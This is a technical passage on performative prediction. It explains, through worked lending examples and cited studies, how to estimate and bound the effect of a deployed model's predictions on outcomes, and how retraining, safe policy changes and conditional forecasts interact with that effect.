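### Long memories and lasting shocks

The method fails if older recommendations still affect viewing directly. Suppose each video recommended last week adds 0.05 hours to next week's viewing, perhaps because people save videos for later. Ben received four more recommendations than Anna last week, so next week he watches 0.6 hours more than she does instead of 0.4. The auditor then estimates an effect of 0.3 when the true effect is 0.2.

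Shocks that persist cause an error in the other direction. Anna's viewing this week was 5.4 hours above expectation and Ben's was 2.6 above. If a tenth of each shock carries over, Anna gains 0.54 hours next week and Ben gains 0.26. The gap shrinks to 0.12 hours, and the estimated effect falls to 0.06. A craze for cooking videos could easily last longer than a week, so the assumption of independent shocks deserves at least as much scrutiny as the assumption of short memory.

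An auditor could hold more of the past fixed, but this leaves less of the variation that the method relies on. Cheng and colleagues compared the two choices in simulations with 256 records. Older consumption and recommendations had direct effects in these simulations, which the short-memory method ignored. When these effects were no stronger than the recent ones, the short-memory method was more accurate in systems with at least eight variables. When they were ten or more times as strong, it was more accurate only with about 77 variables or more. Ignoring the distant past can therefore be more accurate when data are scarce, even though it biases the estimate. The simulations used independent shocks, so they do not cover a lasting craze.

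The model is also additive, so ten extra recommendations have the same effect on a heavy viewer as on someone who rarely watches. The regression estimator depends on this assumption. The adjustment formula works despite differences between users because it compares people with the same consumption, which is why Cheng and colleagues chose it for their simulator. But its estimate is then an average over current users, and may not hold after a new recommender changes how much they watch.

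A platform whose recommendations already contain some randomness can avoid most of these assumptions. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes logging each item a user saw, an item the algorithm could have shown instead, and the relative probability of the two. If the algorithm chose at random between a cooking video and a football video, the user's hidden tastes may explain why those two were the options, but not which one appeared. Platforms can recover the probabilities by rerunning the algorithm with its logged settings or, for text from a language model, from the probability of each word fragment. An outside auditor would need the platform's cooperation to get such a log, and a deterministic recommender could not produce one.

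## Relying on assumptions about the shape of the effect

A lender may have only one deterministic model, no labels with cutoffs and no input unrelated to default. It can still estimate the effect of its predictions if it assumes that the features' direct effect on default has a simpler shape than the model. Under that assumption, any part of the default rate that follows the model's more complicated shape must come from the prediction.

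### A curved score and a straight direct effect

Suppose the lender's model is ŷ = 2x + 0.01x² instead of ŷ = 2x, and its applicants have baseline risks between 0 and 20. The true default rate is still x + 0.5ŷ, which now equals 2x + 0.005x². Applicants with x = 10 receive a score of 21 and default at a rate of 20.5.

The lender again looks for a rule of the form ax + bŷ. Putting in the new score gives

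(a + 2b)x + 0.01bx²

To match the records, a + 2b must be 2 and 0.01b must be 0.005, so b is 0.5 and a is 1. The lender already had the first equation. The second comes from the bend in the default rate as baseline risk rises. Since the lender has assumed that the direct effect is a straight line, only the score can have caused the bend.

Example 3.1 in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' paper has the same form, with the model γx² + ξx. The two coefficients are unique only if γ is not zero, because otherwise the second equation disappears.

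Here, the rival rule from the proof of Proposition 3, which gives the prediction no effect, is 2x + 0.005x². It still fits every record, and the lender excludes it only by assuming a straight line. The squared term therefore works like an instrument, because the lender assumes it has no direct effect on default.

### Proposition 5

Proposition 5 generalises the example. It assumes that the outcome has the form

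Y = g(x) + αŷ + noise

with α above zero. The direct effect g belongs to a known class of functions, such as straight lines, and any weighted sum of two functions in the class is also in the class. If the deployed model f is not a multiple of any function in the class, then M is identifiable, even though f is deterministic.

The proof is short. Suppose a second rule, g′(x) + α′ŷ, fits the records equally well. Since ŷ always equals f(x) in the records, subtracting one rule from the other gives

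g(x) − g′(x) = (α′ − α)f(x)

The left side is a weighted sum of two functions in the class, so it is in the class too. If α′ and α differed, f would be a multiple of a function in the class, which the proposition rules out. So α′ equals α, and g′ equals g.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model overparameterized. In machine learning the word usually describes a model with more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, but here it means that the model's shape is more complex than the direct effect's. If the direct effect is a straight line, a quadratic formula with two parameters qualifies, but a neural network with a million parameters that computes a straight line does not. The difference in shape must also appear in the data. If all applicants had one of two baseline risks, a straight line could pass through both scores, and the curve would not help.

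The result extends to effects that are not proportional to the prediction, as long as they still add to the direct effect. The requirement then applies to the effect of the score as a function of x, so a curved model may not be enough. Suppose the lender's table of interest rates undoes the curve, so that interest, and the defaults it causes, rise in a straight line with x. If the direct effect is x points of default and interest adds another x, the default rate is 2x. A lender that fits ax + bŷ will find b = 0 and conclude that its scores have no effect, when they cause half of all defaults.

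### Simulations with more complex models

In the Census simulation, adding the prediction to the inputs made forecasts worse when the deployed model was linear. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then added the squares and products of the deployed model's features to its inputs, and kept the direct effect and the outcome model linear. With this change, the outcome model matched the accuracy of a forecaster trained on the new model's own data.

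Another version of the experiment used small neural networks. The direct effect and the outcome model each had three hidden units, the effect of the prediction was 0.5, and the researchers varied the width of the deployed model. The outcome model's error fell as the deployed model became wider, and including the prediction clearly helped once the deployed model had more than three units. Proposition 5 does not strictly cover this case, because the sum of two three-unit networks can need six units, so the idea seems to work somewhat more broadly than the proposition guarantees.

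The researchers built the key assumption into both simulations. In the first, the deployed model learned its curves from real incomes, but the simulated outcomes were generated with a linear direct effect. If income really rises with age and then levels off, the predictions included that curve and the simulated direct effect left it out, whereas real outcomes would have put it in both. The researchers tested a wrongly shaped outcome model only with yes-or-no predictions, so those tests don't show how much damage having the same curve in both would do.

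### How many loans the curve requires

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that moderate amounts of data were enough in their simulations. The lender needs much more because its score curves so slightly. If baseline risks are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the score differs from its best-fitting straight line by at most two thirds of a point, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Only this difference provides information about the effect, so the records are about as informative as an experiment that added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

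For a graded outcome with a standard deviation of 10 points, a lender needs about 450,000 loans to estimate the effect of its predictions with a standard error of 0.05. If it randomly added two points to each prediction or subtracted two, it would need 10,000. Without that randomization, a lender that records only whether each borrower defaulted needs more than six million.

A wider range of applicants greatly reduces the number of loans needed. With baseline risks up to 40, about 28,000 loans would be enough for the graded outcome, because the curve moves further from any straight line. But the direct effect must then be linear over twice the range.

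Retraining reduces the model's curvature, just as it weakens an instrument. A model refitted to these loans has half the curvature, so the lender needs four times as many loans for the same precision.

### A bend in the direct effect

Now suppose the direct effect is x + 0.005x² instead of x. Between 0 and 20 it is never more than about a third of a point from its best-fitting straight line. The default rate becomes

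x + 0.005x² + 0.5(2x + 0.01x²) = 2x + 0.01x²

which is exactly the score. The lender, still assuming a straight line, finds that a is 0 and b is 1. Its estimate is twice the true effect, yet the rule fits perfectly. More loans only make the lender more certain that the effect is 1.

Other bends lead to other errors:

| True direct effect | Estimated effect (true value 0.5) | Forecast for the candidate ŷ = x at x = 10 | True rate |
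|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| x + 0.001x² | 0.6 | 14 | 15.1 |
| x + 0.005x² | 1.0 | 10 | 15.5 |
| x − 0.005x² | 0 | 20 | 14.5 |

The errors are large because the lender divides the bend in the default rate by the tiny bend in the score. They would be smaller if the score had a stronger bend, or if the forecast were for a candidate model close to the deployed one.

The lender will estimate an effect of 1, whatever the true effect is, whenever the model's predictions match the default rates at every x and the model is more complex than the assumed class. The rule ŷ fits perfectly because the predictions are accurate, and Proposition 5 implies that no other rule in the class fits because the model is more complex. A perfectly accurate model also satisfies f = g + αf. If α is not 1, then f = g/(1 − α), so the model is a multiple of the direct effect and cannot be more complex than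 it.

The method therefore needs a deployed model that is somewhat wrong. In the first version of the example, applicants with x = 20 had a score of 44 but defaulted at a rate of 42. In the second version, the model is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict their predictions. A lender that keeps its model accurate through regular retraining has the most reason to distrust this method, especially if the estimated effect is close to 1.

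### Why a more flexible outcome model does not help

If the lender adds a squared term to its outcome model to allow for a possible bend, the rule becomes ax + dx² + bŷ. When the true direct effect is the original straight one, matching the records requires a + 2b = 2 and d + 0.01b = 0.005. These two equations have three unknowns, so b can again have any value.

Any outcome model that can imitate the deployed model has this problem. A large neural network or a set of decision trees usually can, and its estimate then depends on how the software breaks ties. An analyst who uses this method must choose an outcome model less flexible than the deployed one, and again cannot use held-out accuracy to make that choice.

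Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) warn in *Positivity*, a paper on coverage in epidemiology, that machine learning does not fix missing coverage. In their small example, all 15 people with one combination of traits received the same treatment. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives usable estimates if each final group in a tree must contain at least ten people. If the minimum is five, the forest can estimate that those 15 people had zero probability of receiving the other treatment, and the calculation then divides by zero. The usable estimates therefore depend on a software setting with no medical basis.

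### The same problem in wage studies

Economists call this identification by functional form and have argued about it for decades in studies of wages. Researchers observe wages only for people who work, and those people may differ from people who don't. James Heckman's selection model, from the 1970s, has one equation for wages and another for whether a person works. Among workers, the average wage equals a linear function of the features plus a correction that depends on the chance of working. That chance also depends on features, so the correction can be a fixed function of the variables already in the wage equation, just as a deterministic model's score is a fixed function of its features.

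The usual solution is a variable that affects whether people work but not what they earn. Without one, Heckman's model can separate the correction from the direct effect only because the correction is curved, and the exact curve comes from assuming that the unobserved factors are normally distributed. In *Selection Without Exclusion*, Honoré and Hu (2020) dropped the normality assumption but kept the rest of the model. The data then no longer determined a single value for the effect. In one constructed example with a true effect of 1, any value between 0.63 and 1.00 was possible.

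In *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable*, Kim and Lee (2025) recover a single value using an assumption very close to the one in Proposition 5. They assume the wage equation is linear but allow the chance of working to have a complicated shape. Their result holds as long as the linear terms in the wage equation cannot reproduce that shape. An analyst can check in the data whether the chance of working is nonlinear, just as the lender can inspect its own formula, but cannot check whether the direct effect is linear.

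When Kim and Lee applied their method to US wage gaps by race and gender, their estimates often fell outside the ranges given by Honoré and Hu's method. The two methods make different assumptions about who works, so the choice of assumptions can matter even in a large national survey.

*Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) similarly restricts the shape of the selection equation. It calls this restriction "largely innocuous" because nonlinear functions are common in the real world. But if they are common, the direct effect may well be nonlinear too.

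The assumption is also easier to defend for wages than for a deployed model. People decide whether to work for many reasons besides pay, including childcare and health, so the two equations have some reason to differ in shape. Developers fit a lending model to defaults, which the direct effect helps to produce, so there is less reason to expect the model's predictions and the direct effect to differ in shape.

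### What could justify the assumption

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that there is no reason to expect features and predictions to affect the outcome in similar ways. This is plausible for lending, where baseline risk might reflect an unstable job, whereas a score affects the outcome through monthly payments. But the method requires the features' direct effect to differ in shape from the deployed model, and a well-trained model reproduces the nonlinearities in that effect.

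The lender has a better case if it knows that the model's extra complexity came from something other than the direct effect. The curve might come from a manager's adjustment for high scores, or from a vendor that trained the model on borrowers in another country. A model trained on a few hundred loans also has accidental bumps that will not appear in later borrowers' defaults. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest that natural inaccuracies in predictions can make the predictions' effect identifiable. If a curve remains after many rounds of retraining, however, it probably reflects the direct effect.

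Older records can also help. If the lender once charged everyone the same interest rate, a graph of default against baseline risk from that period would show the shape of the direct effect. If the graph was a straight line, a later recession might have made it steeper without making it curved.

Estimating the effect from a sharp bend in the model requires a weaker assumption than estimating it from a gentle curve. Suppose the lender predicts 2x but caps the prediction at 40, so all applicants with baseline risks above 20 get the same score. The default rate rises by two points per point of x below the cap and by one point above it. If the direct effect of x has the same slope on both sides, the effect of the prediction is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. This method, which economists call a regression kink design, allows the direct effect to have almost any shape, as long as its slope does not change suddenly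 at the cap.

If baseline risks ranged from 10 to 30, with the same graded outcome, the lender would need only about 4,800 loans. The 0.005x² term that doubled the earlier estimate would lower this one only from 0.5 to 0.45.

Stronger curvature can still be mistaken for a kink. In *A Permutation Test for the Regression Kink Design*, Ganong and Jäger (2017) found in simulations based on data from existing studies that smooth curves could produce statistically significant effects where none existed. In an earlier version, *A Permutation Test and Estimation Alternatives for the Regression Kink Design* (2014), they proposed a check that uses placebo estimates. The lender could estimate a change in slope at many points where its formula has no kink. If these placebo estimates are often as large as the estimate at the cap, the lender has little evidence of an effect.

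### Refitting under several shapes

A lender that relies on a shape should at least show how much the answer depends on it. Take the original version of the example, with a straight direct effect, and suppose the lender tries five shapes that it considers plausible. It multiplies each shape by a coefficient and adds bŷ. All five rules fit the records perfectly:

| Assumed shape of the direct effect | Estimated effect | Forecast for the candidate ŷ = x at x = 10 |
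|---|---|---|
| x + 0.0025x² | 0 | 20.5 |
| x + 0.002x² | 0.17 | 18.7 |
| x | 0.50 | 15.0 |
| x − 0.002x² | 0.64 | 13.4 |
| x − 0.005x² | 0.75 | 12.3 |

Each of these shapes stays within two points of x at every baseline risk in the data, yet the resulting estimates range from zero to one and a half times the true effect. A lender that reported only the estimate of 0.50, with its standard error of 0.05, would greatly overstate how precisely it knows the effect.

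*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) describes Young and Holsteen's 2017 method for including this variation in the reported uncertainty. The analyst fits every plausible version of the model and divides the preferred estimate by a total standard error, which combines sampling error with the spread between versions. The five estimates above have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If each also has a sampling error of 0.05, including the spread reduces the ratio from 10 to less than 2.

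The spread of the estimates depends on which shapes the analyst includes. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) discusses a related measure, the standard deviation of an estimate across different ways of splitting the sample, and notes that adding irrelevant variables can shrink it. A lender could likewise make its spread look small by trying twenty shapes that are all nearly straight. The lender should choose the shapes before seeing the estimates and publish the full list.

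*How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a measure, the robustness radius, that does not shrink when the analyst adds more shapes near the preferred one. It is the smallest distance from the main estimate that could contain all the alternatives, after allowing for sampling error. For the lender it would be slightly below 0.5. But using the radius means treating the main estimate as correct and the alternatives as approximations, and here the records give no reason to prefer the straight line. Prallon also notes that such checks cannot measure bias beyond the versions the analyst tried.

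An assumed shape can be wrong and still be useful. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, found that a model of how predictions change the data, if its errors are not too large, can lead to a good predictive model much faster than methods that assume nothing about the feedback. For the lender, even a bend of a third of a point is too large an error, because its score is so close to a straight line.

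The lender could test its estimate with a small experiment. Adding or subtracting two points at random on about 1,100 loans would give a standard error of 0.15 for the graded outcome, which is small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.5 from an effect of 1.

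## Deciding on a new model when coverage is incomplete

A lender may have no experiment, no second model and no assumption about shape that it trusts, and it still has to decide whether to replace its model. It cannot calculate the default rate under the candidate, but it can often narrow the rate to a range, and a range is sometimes enough. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the candidate on past cases and mark those for which it would issue a prediction that no case with the same features received.
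2. For each marked case, measure the distance from the candidate's prediction to the nearest one in the records.
3. Work out the best and worst outcomes that fit both the records and a stated limit on the effect of the prediction.
4. Compare the whole range with current results, and choose between the candidate, a small step towards it, a trial and no change.

### Bounding the default rate

All past applicants with x = 10 received a score of 20, and 20% of them defaulted. Suppose the lender is willing to assume that each point of predicted risk adds between 0 and 1 point of default. Lowering the score to 10 then gives a default rate between 10 and 20, and lowering it to 18 gives one between 18 and 20. In general, if the effect per point lies between l and u and the score falls by d points, the new rate lies between

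observed rate − u × d and observed rate − l × d

The width of the range is (u − l) × d, so it grows with the distance from the old score and with the lender's uncertainty about the effect:

| Assumed effect of one predicted point | Default rate at a score of 18 | Default rate at a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 18 to 22 | 10 to 30 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 18 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
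| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 18.6 to 19.4 | 13 to 17 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 19 | 15 |

The loan records are consistent with an effect of any size, so the limits have to come from other sources, such as experiments on interest rates. In the Mexican credit card experiment, the default rate changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point for each percentage point change in the interest rate, so an upper limit of 1 is generous unless the lender's interest rates rise very steeply with the score.

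A limit on the effect of each point of the score also rules out jumps. In the earlier example, where the interest rate changes abruptly at a score of 15, moving applicants with x = 10 from a score of 16 to 14 lowers default by five points, but the assumed limit allows only two. The lender should therefore check its table of interest rates before relying on such a limit.

The lender can bound the default rate for the whole loan book by adding the known contribution of one group of applicants to the range of possible contributions from the rest. Suppose baseline risks x are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and a candidate model keeps the score of 2x for applicants with risks up to 30 but lowers it to x for the others. The first group makes up 60% of applicants and defaults at an average rate of 30, so it contributes 18 points to the overall default rate. The others now default at an average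 rate of 80. Under the candidate, their rate would be between 40 and 80, which contributes 16 to 32 points. The overall rate would then be between 34 and 50, compared with 50 today. The true rate under the candidate is 42. Without any limit on the effect, the range would be 18 to 58, and the lender could not rule out an increase.

### Bounds from similar cases

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the problem in the same way. They use data from an old policy, a rule that chooses an action from a person's features, to assess how a new policy would perform. Their assumption concerns the features rather than the prediction. For a fixed action, they assume that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two people's features.

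A lender that issues only two labels can use this method, which assumes a limit on how fast the default rate under a label changes with x. In the earlier example with a cutoff at x = 20, applicants just below the cutoff received the low-risk label and defaulted at a rate of almost 30, and nobody with x = 30 received that label. If the default rate under the label changes by at most 1.5 points per point of x, then it can differ by at most 15 points at x = 30, which puts it between 15 and 45. The additive calculation gave exactly 40, but it required a stronger assumption.

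Every pair of people limits each other's outcomes, but Khan and colleagues prove that pairs in which neither person is covered can be ignored when finding the range. If Carla's outcome is known and Dan's and Eve's are not, the distance from Carla to Eve by way of Dan is never shorter than the direct distance, so Dan never tightens the limit on Eve. A simple formula therefore gives the worst case for each uncovered person by comparing that person with the covered ones, which avoids a very large optimization problem when there are many cases and features.

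They tested the method on visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose featured articles at random. They kept the visits that fitted a more selective policy, which showed some users only the half of the articles expected to do well. Then they estimated what the click rate would be if fewer users got this restricted selection. The least restrictive policy they tried lacked coverage for 16.8% of visits, and the one closest to the old policy lacked it for 4.3%. With L = 1, the ranges for these two policies were 73.5% and 91.5% narrower than those that assumed only that a click rate lies between 0 and 1. A fitted model that simply extrapolated overestimated the click rates, most of all for the policies furthest from the old one, where the ranges were also widest.

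Choosing L still requires judgement, because the records give only a minimum. L cannot be smaller than the steepest slope among covered cases, but the slope may be steeper where there are no data. In the lender's earlier example of a fading effect, the default rate under the low-risk label rose by one point for each point of x wherever the lender could observe it, but by three points for each point of x between x = 30 and x = 40. A limit of 1.5 puts the rate at x = 40 between 0 and 60, but the true rate was 70.

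Khan and colleagues therefore advise against choosing one value of L in advance. An organization can instead state what the new policy has to achieve and find the largest L for which that result is still guaranteed. One of the Yahoo policies would have had a click rate of at least 4.5% for any L up to 0.5, so the remaining question is whether 0.5 is a plausible upper limit for L.

The ranges also don't account for sampling error. In a second test, on records of yeast proteins, Khan and colleagues knew the true value and counted how often the range contained it or missed it by no more than 0.01. With L = 3, this happened in 65% of samples of 1,000 records and 97% of samples of 10,000. For ranges that assumed nothing about smoothness, it happened in only 75% of samples of 1,000, and a wrong smoothness assumption can't explain those misses. A lender with few loans should therefore widen its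 range, but Khan and colleagues leave proper confidence intervals to future work.

### Changing a rule only where the worst case is acceptable

Making a decision from a range requires a rule for choosing, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) develops a cautious one. The paper studies a risk assessment that US judges see when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The assessment computes its scores and recommendations by fixed rules, so the records contain no two people with the same features but different recommendations. A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, which reveals the effect of providing it but not what would happen under different scoring rules.

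The method calculates the worst result each new rule could have, given the records and an assumed limit such as smoothness, and picks the rule whose worst result is best. The existing rule is always among the options, and the records show how well it performs. A new rule replaces it only if the new rule's worst result is still an improvement. Wherever the data are too weak to establish this, the method keeps the old decision. With limited data, the policy-maker can also cap the probability that the new rule is worse than the old one. This protection fails if the assumed limit is wrong, and it depends on how the policy-maker weighs a crime against an unnecessary detention.

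The method's caution also makes its ranges wider. When Khan and colleagues ran it on the yeast data, its ranges were 43% to 58% wider than those from their own method. The extra width supports a guarantee for searches over many rules, and an analyst judging a single candidate does not need that guarantee.

The lending example shows how such a rule works. Suppose that for every 100 lent, taking one point off the score costs 0.3 in interest, and each point of default avoided saves 1. The candidate lowers the score at x = 10 by ten points, so it costs 3 and saves between 0 and 10. The net result is between −3 and 7, and the lender keeps its current model because the worst case is a loss. Switching would actually have gained 2. If outside evidence raised the lower limit of the effect from 0 to 0.4, the worst case would be a gain of 1, and the lender would adopt the candidate. The lender only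 needs to know whether the effect is above 0.3, which is much easier to establish than its exact size.

### A small step, a trial or no change

A one-off comparison of worst cases gives no credit for what the lender would learn from a change. Lowering the score from 20 to 18 could lose at most 0.6 per 100 lent, and the resulting default rate would narrow the range for every lower score. The table assumes that the economy stays the same and that the effect is still known only to lie between 0 and 1:

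| Lowest score tried at x = 10 | Observed default rate | Range for a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 to 20 |
| 18 | 19 | 11 to 19 |
| 14 | 17 | 13 to 17 |
| 12 | 16 | 14 to 16 |

At a score of 14, the lender has avoided three points of default at a cost of 1.8, so it is ahead by 1.2. Lowering the score to 10 costs another 1.2 in interest. Even if this last step prevented no defaults, the lender would end up no worse off than when it started.

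Small changes to the model are also safer when the lender can estimate the effect. In the simulation with 5,000 records by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the outcome model's errors grew as the new model differed more from the deployed one. This happened because a small mistake in the estimated effect matters more when the models are further apart, and because few records had noise large enough to resemble a distant model's predictions. The researchers therefore advise organizations to stay within a "trust region" around the deployed model, where the forecasts are likely to hold.

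Small steps are slow. If loans take two years to mature, going from 20 to 10 in steps of two points takes ten years, and the economy will change in that time. A trial that randomly assigns some applicants to the candidate takes two years and measures the default rate at a score of 10 directly, if there are enough loans. The worst-case loss per participant is larger, since a ten-point cut could lose 3 per 100 lent instead of 0.6, but the lender can limit the total loss by limiting the number of participants.

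A trial is therefore the better choice when outcomes take a long time to appear, when the candidate is far from the old model, or when a small step would change too little to measure. Small steps make more sense when outcomes arrive quickly and the organization can reverse each change. If the range includes serious and irreversible harm, such as deaths among patients who would lose a treatment, and no acceptable trial could exclude it, the organization should keep the current model. Keeping the current model can still cause harm. At x = 10, the lender's model causes ten defaults per hundred loans and will keep causing them while the lender gathers evidence.

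### Retraining without measuring the effect

Many organizations skip all this and retrain their model regularly on new records. For the lender, retraining does converge. Each model ŷ = kx leads to a retrained model with the slope 1 + 0.5k, so starting from the candidate, the sequence is:

| Model in use | Default rate at x = 10 | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| x | 15 | 1.5x |
| 1.5x | 17.5 | 1.75x |
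| 1.75x | 18.75 | 1.875x |
| 1.875x | 19.4 | 1.94x |
| 2x | 20 | 2x |

Retraining undoes any improvement because it ends at 2x, the stable model that causes half of all defaults. A lender that adopted the candidate to reduce defaults and then retrained as usual would lose three quarters of the benefit after two updates. Each update would look like a correction because the previous model had underpredicted default.

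The sequence converges because the effect is below 1. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by the effect, so an effect of 0.5 halves it. With an effect of 1.2, a distance of one point would grow to about six points after ten rounds. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) give a general version of this condition, under which retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss.

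Liley and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed repeated updates to risk scores that lead to interventions. They showed that successive scores may settle where they predict their own effect, or may alternate between two values. In the earlier example, a model's alarms prevented bad outcomes, so the retrained version stopped raising them. If the scores alternate, the bad outcomes return and the next version raises alarms again. The paper also shows that results can get worse even while the methods for fitting the model improve. Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied a related loop in which a model's mistakes influence the labels that developers use to retrain it, so an update can add to the errors it was meant to correct.

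An alternative is to look for the model with the lowest error on the data its own deployment produces, which researchers call minimizing the performative risk. This target has its own trap when the outcome is yes or no. With Y recorded as 0 or 100, the average squared error at a given x is

(default rate − score)² + default rate × (100 − default rate)

The last term measures how unpredictable individual defaults are, and it shrinks when nearly everyone repays or nearly everyone defaults. A model that influences defaults can therefore reduce its error by making people's behaviour more uniform:

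| Baseline risk | Score | Default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 (stable) | 20 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 80 (stable) | 80 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 |

At x = 10, the best score under this measure is 0, which also prevents defaults. At x = 40, the best score is 100, which causes ten more defaults per hundred loans than the stable model. Minimizing performative risk helps borrowers only if the risk measure includes their outcomes, for example by adding a penalty for each default.

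Finding the minimum also requires knowing how outcomes respond. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Jia and colleagues (2025) that protects against mistakes about this response. The method considers a set of possible responses and chooses a model that does well under the worst of them. The analyst has to fix the size of this set beforehand, just as the lender has to choose its limits of 0 and 1. The analyst therefore still needs to know a bound on the effect, though not the exact effect.

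### Forecasts for each possible action

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting the outcome of each action separately. The United Nations climate panel does this when it forecasts temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates the advantage with a simplified COVID-19 example. The government responds to a forecast of many infections by imposing social distancing, which prevents them, and to a forecast of few by doing nothing, which lets the virus spread. Either forecast is therefore wrong, but the pair of forecasts "few with distancing, many without" is correct whatever the government decides.

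The lender's two default rates at x = 10 in the earlier example, 10% on a cheap loan and 30% on an expensive one, form a conditional forecast. If loan officers react by offering more cheap loans, fewer people default, but both rates remain correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal diagram alone guarantees a correct forecast only if the action blocks every path between forecast and outcome. The forecast must again affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden cause may link the action to the outcome in a way that reopens a path between forecast and outcome.

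Conditional forecasts still require data on each action. If the lender has given every applicant with x = 10 an expensive loan, its records establish the 30% default rate on those loans but contain nothing about cheap loans. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for actions people might take from forecasts that are also correct for actions nobody takes. Suppose a model wrongly forecasts a 40% default rate on cheap loans. The officers avoid them, the expensive loans default at 30% as forecast, and the lender never discovers the mistake. Conditioning on the action removes the dependence on the forecast, but the lender still has to give some of these applicants cheap loans or put bounds on the default rate those loans would have.

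The same gap can reward dishonest forecasts. Forecasters are often paid by a scoring rule, a formula that compares the forecast with what happened, and a good rule gives the highest average payment for an honest forecast. The common Brier score, for example, subtracts the squared error. If borrowers default at a rate of 40% on a cheap loan and 90% on an expensive one, an honest forecaster has an average squared error of 0.24 when the officers choose the cheap loan and 0.09 when they choose the expensive one. The forecaster therefore gains by claiming that 95% would default on the cheap loan, because the officers then choose the expensive loan and nobody checks the claim.

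Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail when forecasts affect outcomes, and they offer two remedies. The first applies when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and it pays the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a suitably scaled accuracy score. The second is to pay the forecaster more when the forecast is closer to the distribution of outcomes it leads to, with the difference measured by an estimate that is right on average. They also show that conditional forecasts fitted with suitable scores can stay the same through retraining and still be correct. Such forecasts avoid the problem that retraining changes the outcomes ordinary predictions have to match, but they still require data on each action.

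### Changing the world and learning from it

Rodemann and colleagues examine what an organization can guarantee about a model when the people in its training data have reacted to earlier versions. In their main example, job centres in Bavaria use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets job training. The job training changes who finds work, the centres retrain the model on the new records, and the employment agency then wants to use it throughout Germany. The researchers assume only that the data do not change abruptly in response to the model, and do not specify how the data change.

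They derive an upper limit on how much worse the model could be than the best available one for the original population. The part of this limit that comes from people's reactions is proportional to

(m/n)^(1/p) × (1 + r + r² + …)

Here n is the number of people in the sample and m is the largest number whose data change in any round. p depends on how one measures distance between datasets, and r combines the strength of people's reactions with the sensitivity of the fitted model to its data. Each further round of retraining adds a term to the sum, which grows exponentially if r is above 1 and levels off if r is below 1. Collecting more records shrinks the rest of the limit but not this part, unless the share of people who react also falls towards zero.

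Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Helping more job seekers makes the records a less reliable guide to people the model has not yet affected. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model appears accurate until it is launched nationally.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the size of the limit with German labour market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had a change in at least one feature within 14 days. They treat these changes as reactions to predictions and calculate, with 95% confidence, that the retrained model's logistic loss on the original population exceeds its training loss by at most 0.3. About 0.29 of this comes from the reactions and 0.01 from sampling. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance would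 have a loss of 0.69, so the guarantee is loose even with 3% of people reacting. The records contain no actual predictions, and they present the calculation only as an illustration.

They show that the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee, but it is not necessarily the most accurate. If the lender had started with scores of zero for everyone, its first fitted model would have been ŷ = x, which underpredicts default by five points at x = 10 once in use. Retraining would have corrected this, because later borrowers react the same way as earlier ones. The first model has the tightest guarantee because the guarantee must also hold if later borrowers react in the opposite way to earlier ones.

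Despite this trade-off, random scores and second models are useful even though they change borrowers' outcomes. A lender that deliberately varies its scores and records them can compare borrowers who received different scores and so learn how they react. Rodemann and colleagues allow for reactions of unknown form, which only blur the picture of the original population. They still use later data to learn one thing about the reaction. They recommend keeping the first model but using every later sample to estimate how many people will react, which tightens the guarantee. A lender that gives everyone a new score at once changes as many lives as it would with a randomized rollout, but learns much less about how borrowers react.
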